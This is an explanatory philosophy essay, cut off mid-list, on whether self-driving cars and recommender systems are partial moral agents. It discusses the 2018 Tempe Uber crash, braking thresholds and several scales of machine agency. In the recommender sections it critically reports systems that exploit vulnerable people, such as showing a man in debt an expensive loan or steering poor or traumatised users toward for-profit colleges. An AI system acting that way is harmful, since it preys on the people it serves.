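# Self-Driving Cars and Recommender Systems as Partial Moral Agents: What People Owe Them and Who Answers for Them

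## What are moral agents and moral patients?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, in some models with a human supervising and in others with no human watching. A recommender system predicts what a person will buy, click or watch and uses that prediction to choose what to show them. Both make choices that help or harm people, but neither has the understanding that people expect of a responsible adult. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine is a moral agent, even a limited one, and about what would follow if it were. People might then have duties toward the machine, or the only duties might be those of the people who design, sell and use it.

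In one invented case, a car with no human supervisor is driving along a shopping street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The software brakes, and the car stops a metre short of her. In another, a man who has fallen behind on his debts visits an online shop. The shop's software can show him an advert for a cheap loan from a credit union or one for an expensive loan that pays out within the hour. It predicts that he is more likely to click on the expensive loan, so it shows him that advert. The loan case is close to real practice. Müller's survey of the field, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes online sellers who use any legal means to exploit biases in their customers' behaviour, and algorithms that can target one person with just the input likely to influence that person.

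The pedestrian may feel grateful, though it is unclear whether there is anyone to thank. The borrower may feel that someone has taken advantage of him, which could be the shop, the lender, the programmers or, on some views, the software itself. If the pedestrian is shaken and kicks the car's door, she has probably wronged its owner. It sounds odd to ask whether she has also wronged the car, but a reasoned answer requires some definitions.

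### Agents, responsibility and patients

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it consideration for its own sake. Most people are both moral agents and moral patients.

Writers disagree about what makes something a moral agent. In a much-cited paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) require only that an entity can perform actions for good or evil, not that it have free will, mental states or responsibility. Cholbi (2015), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, gives a stricter definition, under which someone is a moral agent only if others can properly hold them morally responsible. *Moral Agent*, a glossary entry from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, also requires the ability to tell right from wrong. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial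 Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) identifies eight meanings philosophers have given the term, including having moral obligations, being answerable to others and acting competently in moral matters.

To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification for it. Someone can act wrongly without being morally responsible. Semler gives the case of a man who steals a colleague's dog under coercion. People who learn of the coercion may stop blaming him, but the theft was still wrong. Semler extends this point from single cases to a whole class of beings, of which children are the most familiar members. A child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, though she is not yet a fitting target of full blame.

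One could object that the child is simply a responsible agent to a small degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but that a being's actions either can be morally judged or can't. That may draw the line too sharply, since children don't cross it at a particular age, and Semler admits that the borders are vague. Another objection is that adults call the punch wrong only to educate the child. This is easier to answer, because people also call psychopaths' acts wrong without expecting the psychopaths to improve as a result.

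Causing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent. When a pedestrian slips on a patch of ice, the ice is a cause of her injury, but as Semler points out, it did nothing wrong. The words "right" and "wrong" also don't always express moral judgments. When people complain that a malfunctioning computer is "doing the wrong thing", they mean only that it isn't doing what it was made to do. "The car did the right thing" could likewise mean only that the car worked as it should.

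*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. An entity with moral status is also called a moral patient. A rule against scratching parked cars doesn't give cars moral status, because the rule exists for the owners' sake. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total welfare it produces, take moral status to mean that the entity's own pleasures and pains count toward that total. Many other philosophers add that anyone who ignores the entity's claims without justification wrongs the entity itself, rather than merely doing something wrong. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas name two kinds of duty that people can owe to a patient, a duty not to harm it and a duty to benefit it.

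Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and it is the most familiar reason for counting something as a patient. *Agents versus recipients* (Haksar 1998) describes the utilitarian view that people owe every sentient being consideration to the extent that it has feelings. But the definition of a patient doesn't require sentience. Someone can hold without contradiction that a species or a mountain matters for its own sake, and the question comes up in environmental ethics.

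### Five test cases

A healthy adult, an infant, a dog, a company and a rock come out differently under these definitions. The usual answers are these:

| | Is it sentient? | Can its acts be right or wrong? | Is it morally responsible? | Can others wrong it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | Usually no, with some dissent | No | Yes, on most views |
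| Company | No | Disputed | Disputed | Usually no |
| Rock | No | No | No | No |

Adults are the standard example in every column, and Semler thinks they may be the only responsible agents. An infant has no duties but still has the strongest claims on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people give infants the same full moral status as adults, although philosophers have struggled to explain why without extending that status to most animals.

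A dog acts when it fetches, begs or guards. According to *Moral agents* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, young children and animals may be agents in a way that stones, plants and cars are not, but this does not make them moral agents. The entry was written before self-driving cars were sold, but Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024) still does not count computers or cars as moral agents. Delon also describes dogs playing in a park as following tacit rules that are not moral rules. Not everyone agrees about animals. Semler finds it implausible that an animal could be to blame for what it does, but takes more seriously the idea that an animal could act wrongly.

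The company is the hardest of the five examples to classify and the most like a machine. It signs contracts, pollutes rivers and apologises, and people blame it. Floridi and Sanders hold that organisations can play the role of moral agents, and Semler allows that a group might even be responsible if it had the right capacities. But a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff and owners. Haksar (1998), in *Collectives and moral agency*, argues that even God could not make sense of the International Monetary Fund deserving to suffer as a collective. A company therefore seems to be a moral agent but not a moral patient. A sceptic can reply that a company is only a group of people acting under one name, and that each of them is a patient, so it is not an independent example of an agent that isn't a patient.

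The rock needs little comment. If it goes through a window, the person who threw it answers for the damage.

### How the two groups can overlap

Write A for the set of all moral agents and P for the set of all moral patients. Two sets that each have members can stand in only five relations, and *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* opens with them:

1. A = P. Every agent is a patient and every patient is an agent. Healthy adults fit. Infants and dogs do not, unless one counts them as agents or denies that anyone can wrong them. Kant is the usual example of a philosopher who held this view. On one reading he opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat one another.
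2. A ⊂ P. Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents. Infants and dogs are the patients left over.
3. P ⊂ A. Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients. This needs a "pure agent", something that can do right or wrong although nobody could wrong it. The example in the paper is a being like Aristotle's God, which affects the world and which nothing in the world can affect. Infants and dogs have no place here as mere patients.
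4. A and P overlap, and each has members that the other lacks. Adults are in both sets and dogs only in P. The place for those who are only in A is empty unless a god, a company or a machine fills it.
5. A and P have no members in common. Anyone able to do wrong would then be someone whom nobody could wrong. Healthy adults are an immediate counterexample, and the paper calls this option "utterly unrealistic".

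According to Semler, the common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Müller likewise writes that philosophers normally take this to be true. A machine that could act rightly or wrongly, but that nobody could wrong, would be the first undisputed example of an agent that is not a patient, a category that most ethical theories leave empty.

Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* briefly dismisses pure agents, which act but cannot be affected by anything, because they have no clear role in guiding human conduct. That reason does not apply to cars, which can be affected. According to *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents*, Aristotle held that every agent except the unmoved mover is also a patient, meaning something an agent can act on. A car is a patient in that sense because people can damage it, but it is unclear whether the damage could wrong the car.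 Floridi and Sanders also treat artificial agents as possible patients, because people can act on them for good or evil. A machine can be an agent without being a patient only if being a patient requires something more, such as sentience, that the machine lacks.

It is also not obvious why every moral agent should be a moral patient. Semler sets out one argument for this, which is that everything sentient is a patient and only sentient beings can be moral agents, so every moral agent is a patient. The argument is valid, but Semler rejects the premise that agency requires sentience. According to Haksar, there seem to be no moral agents who are not also recipients (Haksar's word for patients), unless "agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about which sense of "agency" to use. Everyday experience does little to settle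 whether agency requires sentience, because the only undisputed moral agents so far are human beings, who are all sentient.

### Three questions that people run together

One can ask whether a self-driving car or a shop's recommender system acts morally, whether anyone can wrong it, and who answers for what it does. The vocabulary makes these questions easy to confuse. Müller explains that an "artificial moral agent" in a demanding sense has both rights and responsibilities. Some authors use a thinner sense, borrowed from software engineering, that involves neither. Showing that a car is an agent in the thinner sense therefore doesn't establish anything about rights or blame.

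Whether a machine acts morally depends on its capacities. Theories of machine moral agency differ on whether a self-driving car's braking is an action at all and, if it is, whether it can be right or wrong. Whether anyone can wrong the machine depends on what makes something a moral patient. Some philosophers argue that agency itself would give a machine a claim on others, but one could also count a machine as a patient without considering it an agent, as people do with infants. The party who answers for a harm need not be the one that did it. On the usual view, a dog that bites a child is not a moral agent, but people can wrong the dog, and its owner answers for the bite.

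It doesn't follow from "the car chose to brake late" alone that the manufacturer is not to blame, or from "the software feels nothing" that nothing it does can be wrong. Each inference needs a further premise, and that premise is usually what is in dispute.

People already divide responsibility for ordinary cars. In Müller's example, the maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for proper maintenance and the public authorities for the condition of the roads. When there is no driver, as in the car that stopped for the pedestrian, the driver's share does not necessarily pass to the car. It might pass to the maker, the owner or nobody. In the loan case, nobody ever had a role like the driver's. The shop chose the software, the lender paid for the advert and the programmers set the system to pursue clicks, and each could truthfully say that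 no person picked that advert for that man.

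## What do self-driving cars and recommenders decide, and how?

Software made the car stop for the pedestrian and made the shop show the man in debt the expensive loan. In each case, it used data to estimate what would probably happen, scored the available options and picked the one with the highest score. Engineers call this a decision, but they don't necessarily mean that it is a moral action.

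### How a car comes to brake

A self-driving car's cameras record shapes and colours. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance, and its radar does the same with radio waves. Software then sorts the readings into objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a single trained component that merges camera, lidar and radar readings over time to identify these objects.

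The car also needs to forecast where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, which matters more than where she is now. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the prediction software tracks each road user's positions over a set period, then uses them and the layout of the scene to project where that person or vehicle will go. Someone who has been walking steadily toward the kerb should get a different forecast from someone standing at a bus stop.

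The remaining step is to choose a path, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes one method. The software holds a fixed list of candidate paths, each a series of points the car would occupy at regular intervals. A scoring model rates every candidate against measures the engineers chose in advance, such as closeness to what human drivers did, safety and obedience to traffic rules. The path with the highest score goes to the vehicle's controls. If that path has the car stopping before it reaches the pedestrian, the car brakes, so the software need not decide separately whether to brake.

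*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) requires a car's planned path to avoid both collisions and the loss of mobility that comes from yielding too much. A car that stopped for every drifting plastic bag would hit nobody, but it would be useless as transport and a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Some companies run these steps as separate programs. Others train an end-to-end system that turns raw sensor readings into a path, which can make it harder to tell afterwards which step went wrong. Waymo (2026) describes combining fast sensor processing for immediate control with a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, for unusual scenes that need more interpretation.

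Cars with similar software can also leave people with very different jobs. In a supervised car, a human at the wheel must watch the road and take over when the software fails. In a robotaxi, the software has to drive without that help. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with only passengers aboard by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a talk by one of the company's managers. Tsui also reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than average human drivers in the same cities. These are the company's own figures.

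### The price of a needless stop

Suppose the sensors pick up a dark shape at the edge of the road, and the software estimates the probability that it is a person as p. Suppose also that braking now would prevent any harm. If the car carries on, the expected cost is p times the cost of hitting someone. If it brakes, the expected cost is the chance that the shape was not a person, 1 − p, times the cost of a needless stop. The car should therefore brake when

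p × (cost of hitting) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop).

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p equal to the penalty for a needless stop divided by the sum of the two penalties. If the penalty is 1,000 for hitting a person and 10 for a needless stop, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the penalty for a needless stop is 50, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. When a shape has a 3% chance of being a person, a car with the first threshold brakes and a car with the second drives on, although both have the same sensors and the same estimate.

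People chose those costs, because no sensor can measure how many jolted passengers are as bad as one injured pedestrian. In a real car the costs may not appear as two numbers, but engineers still choose which human driving the system imitates, which measures go into its score and how much each one counts. A high cost for needless stops can also protect people, since the driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard for no reason.

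Distance matters as much as probability. At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres every second. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the brakes taking effect, the car travels 5.6 metres before it begins to slow. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 8.8 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 14.4 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is plausible for a surprised human, the total is 25.5 metres. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, the car with the half-second delay stops with more than five metres to spare, and the car with the 1.5-second delay hits the person at about 32 km/h.

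Waiting for a better estimate therefore leaves the car less room to stop. Another half-second of readings might show that the shape is a bin bag, but if it is a child, the car has 5.6 metres less in which to brake. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, gives the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

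### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software was doing all the driving, but the car had an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it does not assign legal blame. Its investigators found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, a speed from which it could have stopped in roughly 28 metres at 7 metres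 per second squared, plus whatever distance it covered before the brakes took effect. The NTSB reconstructed what happened instead:

| Seconds before impact | Class the software assigned | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
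| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm and plan to slow gradually |

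Each time the class changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object with no history, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Uber's designers also hadn't programmed it to assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk were trying to cross. It could predict such a crossing from movement alone, but only for an object it had consistently classed as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

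Uber's engineers suppressed the braking deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not warn her during that second. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.

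In terms of the braking formula, the designers had set a heavy penalty for a needless emergency stop and had given no weight to the speed of an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut that to about 29 km/h if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Those results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided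 the dummy or slowed significantly.

Vasquez was the last safeguard. Her phone account records showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip, and in-car video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the cabin videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

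The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

The legal consequences fell mostly on Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons, and she returned the case for further review. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

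In July 2023 the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers told the court that she had been looking at a work messaging app while the show played on another phone, and that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

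After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, account for jaywalking, and brake immediately even if that could only soften a collision. In Uber's own simulation of that night, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The road and her movements were the same, so the difference came from people's decisions about the software.

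### Why trolley problems are a poor guide

The software on that road had poor estimates of what was ahead and where that object was going, and rules about how much certainty was required before braking. It never had to choose between two lives. In most driving decisions, too, the possible harm is obvious and everyone agrees that it would be bad, but its probability is uncertain and changes several times a second.

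Public debate has often focused on a different sort of case. In the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) gives a version in which a self-driving car cannot stop and must hit one of two groups. If it hits two elderly men, two elderly women and a dog, both women die and the others are severely injured. If it hits a young woman with two children, one child dies and the woman and the other child are severely injured. Misselhorn then asks whether it matters that the woman and children are crossing against a red light, and whether it would matter if one of the elderly men were instead a young doctor who could save many lives.

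The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results appeared in 2018, collected millions of decisions from the public about cases in which a self-driving car could not avoid harming someone. Visitors saw two pictures side by side, one for each outcome, and chose between them. The cases varied in the number of passengers and pedestrians, whether any were children and whether the pedestrians were obeying the law. The survey's organisers hoped to learn what people expect of a machine that has to distribute unavoidable harm.

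One criticism is that the answers depend on how researchers ask. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) adapted the survey's pictures for seven studies in the United States and Denmark, covering more than 12,000 decisions. In the first study, the car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Of the people given five seconds to answer, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. The figure also depended on viewpoint. It was 22.8% for people who imagined being the pedestrian and 32.4% for those who imagined being the passenger. Most people in every group still spared the pedestrian, so the answers weren't arbitrary. But a designer who wanted a car to follow the public's preference would have to choose which of these figures to use.

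A more basic criticism is that the pictures leave out uncertainty by showing exactly who will die. Uber's software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and a car that can't reliably recognise a pedestrian can't reliably pick out doctors to favour them.

The dilemmas have some value, because cars do distribute risk. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that in regular driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and that real conflicts arise only in abnormal conditions, such as an unavoidable collision. They want human experts to define in advance which facts matter morally in those conditions, for instance that a pedestrian is a child. Their line between regular and abnormal driving may be too sharp, because the choice between a 1% and a 4.8% braking threshold already moves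 a little risk between pedestrians and the people in and behind the car, and the car applies the chosen threshold on every ordinary trip.

### How a recommender chooses

A recommender works from records of behaviour, such as what a person searched for, clicked on, bought or watched to the end, and what people with similar records did next. A trained model uses these records to estimate the probability that the person will respond to each item the system could show. A simple system ranks the items by that probability, while a more commercial one first multiplies it by what a response is worth to the business. The system then shows the top few items and adds the person's reaction to the records. Items that nobody sees collect no reactions, so an early estimate that is too low can keep a good item out of sight for a long time.

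Suppose a shop can put one of two kettles at the top of a page. A shopper has a 2% chance of buying the first, which earns the shop $15, and a 4% chance of buying the second, which earns it $5. The expected profit is 0.02 × $15 = $0.30 for the first and 0.04 × $5 = $0.20 for the second, so the first kettle goes on top, even though the shopper is twice as likely to buy the second. Over 1,000 such shoppers, the shop sells 20 kettles instead of 40 and makes $300 instead of $200.

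As with the car, people chose what to count. With the same predictions from the model, the second kettle would have ranked above the first if the managers had told the system to rank by probability of sale, or if they had subtracted $6 from the first kettle's margin to allow for customers who regret the purchase. In the latter case, the first kettle's score would have been only 0.02 × $9 = $0.18.

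A recommender can use the same arithmetic to sell a kettle or a product that can ruin someone. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes how algorithms find customers for for-profit colleges in the United States. These colleges are expensive, and Véliz cites evidence that their diplomas help people no more in the job market than not going to college at all. The algorithms look for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans, or whose searches suggest a concern with post-traumatic stress. Véliz points out that the software does not assess whether it is right to prey on such people and can't leave for more ethical work.

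Véliz uses the case to illustrate a philosophical argument and gives no figures for how many people enrolled because of such adverts. A marketer may have told the software to look for poverty and trauma, or the software may have found in past enrolment data that people with those records were more likely to sign up. In the second case, the system would have picked out vulnerable people because they were the most likely buyers, even if nobody had asked it to target them, just as the shop's software picked out a man in debt for the expensive loan.

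### Speed, visibility and scale

Both machines compute quickly, but a recommender's harms take longer to develop. A car has perhaps a second to prevent an injury that nobody can undo. A recommender ranks its items while a page loads, but the student who clicks still has to apply, enrol and borrow, and the debt may last for years. Someone who notices the problem therefore has time to step in.

Harm from a misleading advert is harder to notice than a crash. Police and federal investigators looked into Herzberg's death, and there is a public record of what the software computed at each moment. The student sees only her own screen and can't compare it with what the same system showed a richer person that evening. Even if she later regrets the course, she may blame her own bad judgment. Finding the pattern would require records of many people's adverts, which the companies involved usually hold.

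A ranking rule affects everyone who visits the site. If a million shoppers saw the kettle page, ranking by profit would mean 20,000 fewer sales and $100,000 more in margin. Each braking decision affects only the few people near the car, but companies run the same driving software in many cars. Every Volvo of that model in Uber's test fleet ran the same system as the one that killed Herzberg, so each would have discarded a pedestrian's tracking history in the same way.

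## In what sense are these machines partial moral agents?

A partial moral agent has some of the capacities of a moral agent, usually in one narrow domain, but lacks those needed for moral responsibility. Whether a self-driving car or a recommender system fits that description depends on which capacities one looks for. Philosophers have proposed several scales of machine agency since the early 2000s, and which of the two machines ranks higher depends on the scale.

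### Effects, safeguards and moral reasoning

An influential scale, which the philosopher James Moor published in 2006, has four levels. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), explains them with familiar machines:

- An **ethical impact agent** is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations, usually about safety, in its design. Examples are cockpit alarms that warn of nearby ground and cash machines that check a customer's funds.
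- An **explicit ethical agent** can pick out ethical information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A **full ethical agent** also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means having mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Both machines are impact agents because they can help or harm people. The car is also an implicit ethical agent. The Volvo's own emergency braking is a clear example and works much like the cockpit alarm.

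The car seems to belong on Moor's implicit level, because he reserves the explicit level for machines that adjust general principles to fit different situations. One argument for the explicit level draws on Misselhorn's comparison of an explicit ethical agent to a chess program, which recognises the position, works out the legal moves and calculates which is most promising. A car likewise recognises a pedestrian, predicts where she will go and compares paths, and her presence is surely a morally relevant fact. But the engineers did the moral part of this work before the trip began, when they set the penalty for hitting someone relative to the penalty for stopping needlessly. The software would compare the numbers in the same way if they had set a higher penalty for hitting plastic bags than for hitting children. A car built to Evans and colleagues' plan, with experts listing the morally relevant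 facts in advance, would be closer to the border between the two levels.

Moor also proposes testing a machine by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. Most driving software can't produce such justifications. A vision-language model of the kind Waymo uses for unusual scenes could state a reason why the car stopped, but that would not show that the reason played any part in the braking.

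A shop's system that ranks kettles by profit is only an impact agent. It would become an implicit ethical agent if the managers stopped it from showing expensive loans to people in debt. Moor allows for built-in vices as well as virtues, and Misselhorn's example is a slot machine designed to make people spend as much time and money on it as possible. A recommender designed to keep people watching for as long as possible is similar. The software that helps for-profit colleges find students is harder to classify. It has a built-in vice if a marketer told it to target vulnerable people. If it learned to do so from past data, nobody built the vice in, so a category that depends on design does not quite fit.

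Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and question whether even an aircraft's autopilot is an agent. Misselhorn denies that machines on the two lower levels are agents, because their moral qualities come entirely from the people who use or design them. The levels are also unevenly spaced, so a car on the second of the four is not halfway to being a full moral agent. Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, describes the step from impact to implicit agents as fairly small, the step to explicit agents as much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents as a "huge gulf".

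### Autonomy and sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify machines on two dimensions: autonomy, which is how much a system can do without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, which is how far it takes morally relevant facts into account. Misselhorn's examples show that the two can vary independently. A hammer has neither, and a child safety lock has a little sensitivity but no autonomy. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little or no sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, is the reverse.

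Wallach and Allen call a machine's morality operational when its ethical sensitivity comes entirely from its designers, as with the lock. Functional morality requires the machine itself to assess and respond to moral challenges. *Moral Machines*, as quoted in its Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, describes moral agents as monitoring and regulating their behaviour in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect.

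A car with no human supervisor has high autonomy on the road, more than the same software would have with someone at the wheel ready to take over. Its ethical sensitivity is lower but not zero. It gives more weight to avoiding a person than a bag, and it regulates its behaviour in light of possible harm by changing its path when it predicts a collision. It mostly lacks duties, such as the duty to help, so it may do well on every measure in its score even if it drives past an injured cyclist at a safe distance.

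A recommender also has high autonomy, because nobody approves each advert before a customer sees it. How sensitive it is depends on the definition. Yale Scientific, describing Wallach's scale, defines sensitivity as the inputs a technology can use, so a thermostat is sensitive to temperature. A recommender with long records on every customer would score very highly on that definition. In the loan case, however, the software responds to the man's debts, or to searches that tend to go with debt, by showing him the more expensive loan. A morally relevant fact changes the result in the wrong direction. Ethical sensitivity must require more than access to such facts, and on this stricter meaning the recommender has almost none. It would have a little if the kettle's score took customers' regret into account, although that sensitivity would come from the managers.

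It is unclear whether a self-driving car has operational or functional morality in Wallach and Allen's sense. On Misselhorn's reading, they count an autopilot as having functional morality, in which case a self-driving car should have it too. But Yale Scientific reports Wallach's view that the most advanced machines of the time had only operational morality. The car is hard to classify because its designers chose every penalty in its software but did not decide what it should do about a particular pedestrian at a particular moment. Misselhorn makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its programmers supplied the procedures for choosing moves but couldn't foresee every move. This unpredictability is a reason to credit the car with a thin functional morality, but not a decisive one, because a roulette wheel is unpredictable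 too.

### Learning from experience

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, look for different capacities. They require three things of an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for the chosen move from each box used in the game, and after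 a draw or a win adds more beads of that colour. Eventually Menace stops losing. To someone who watches only the games, Menace changes how it chooses moves, so it is adaptable and counts as an agent. An observer who can also see the boxes and the instructions sees one unchanging procedure applied to different numbers of beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

A recommender that learns continuously works similarly. Suppose the first kettle, which earns $15 a sale, starts to sell badly, so the system lowers its estimate of the chance of a sale from 2% to 1%. The kettle's expected profit falls from $0.30 to $0.15, and the second kettle, at $0.20, takes the top place without anyone at the shop changing the software. The system seems to have changed its preferences to a shopper who checks the page every day, but an engineer who can see the estimates knows that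 it is still multiplying profit by probability.

A self-driving car is interactive, since it brakes when someone steps out. It is arguably autonomous too, because tracking software can keep estimating a pedestrian's position while a parked van hides her from the sensors. But if its software is fixed between updates, it applies the same rules to the thousandth jaywalker as to the first. An observer who watches for a year would see its behaviour change after each update. But engineers decide what to learn from the recordings and whether to release the result, so no car changes its own rules in response to its mistakes. The recommender therefore meets the adaptability criterion better than the car, at least for an observer who can't see the code.

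*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, treats this difference as morally important. It distinguishes the user's view of a system from the designer's, and describes artificial agents as controlled by tables that may or may not be modifiable. From the designer's view, a system with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. A car with fixed software seems to fit that description. The recommender's estimates are more like a modifiable table, although its goal of clicks or profit remains as the managers set it.

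Moral agency probably should not depend so much on learning. If a shop retrained its system every night instead of after every click, the system would be less of a moral agent during the day, although customers would hardly notice the difference. Adaptability is not a moral merit either. A recommender can learn to find vulnerable people, whereas fixed driving software lets a company test a version before anyone rides in it. Relying on what an observer can see also means that a company could turn its software into an agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others, and that people who deal with the software without access to the code need a description that fits their position.

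Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can do good or evil as a moral agent. They suggest treating morality as a threshold on something observable, so that an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for a car were never to hit a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h, Uber's software would be evil because it hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, however many safe trips came before. Many careful human drivers would fail a threshold that counted smaller lapses, and someone still has to decide where to set it.

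They also separate accountability from responsibility. As Tolmeijer and colleagues quote them, an agent is morally accountable for something if the agent is its source and the thing can be morally judged. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states. A car could then be accountable for braking late without deserving blame. This is an unusual meaning of "accountable", which normally implies having to explain oneself. Brey (2014), describing the traditional idea of a moral agent, treats responsibility for actions and accountability for their consequences as a single feature.

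### Rules and supervision

Learning plays no part in the ladder of agency in Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). Each rung applies only within a limited domain:

1. **Basic agency** is pursuing a goal on the basis of a representation of the surroundings. Nyholm borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
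2. **Principled agency** is pursuing a goal within rules, as people do when they play a sport.
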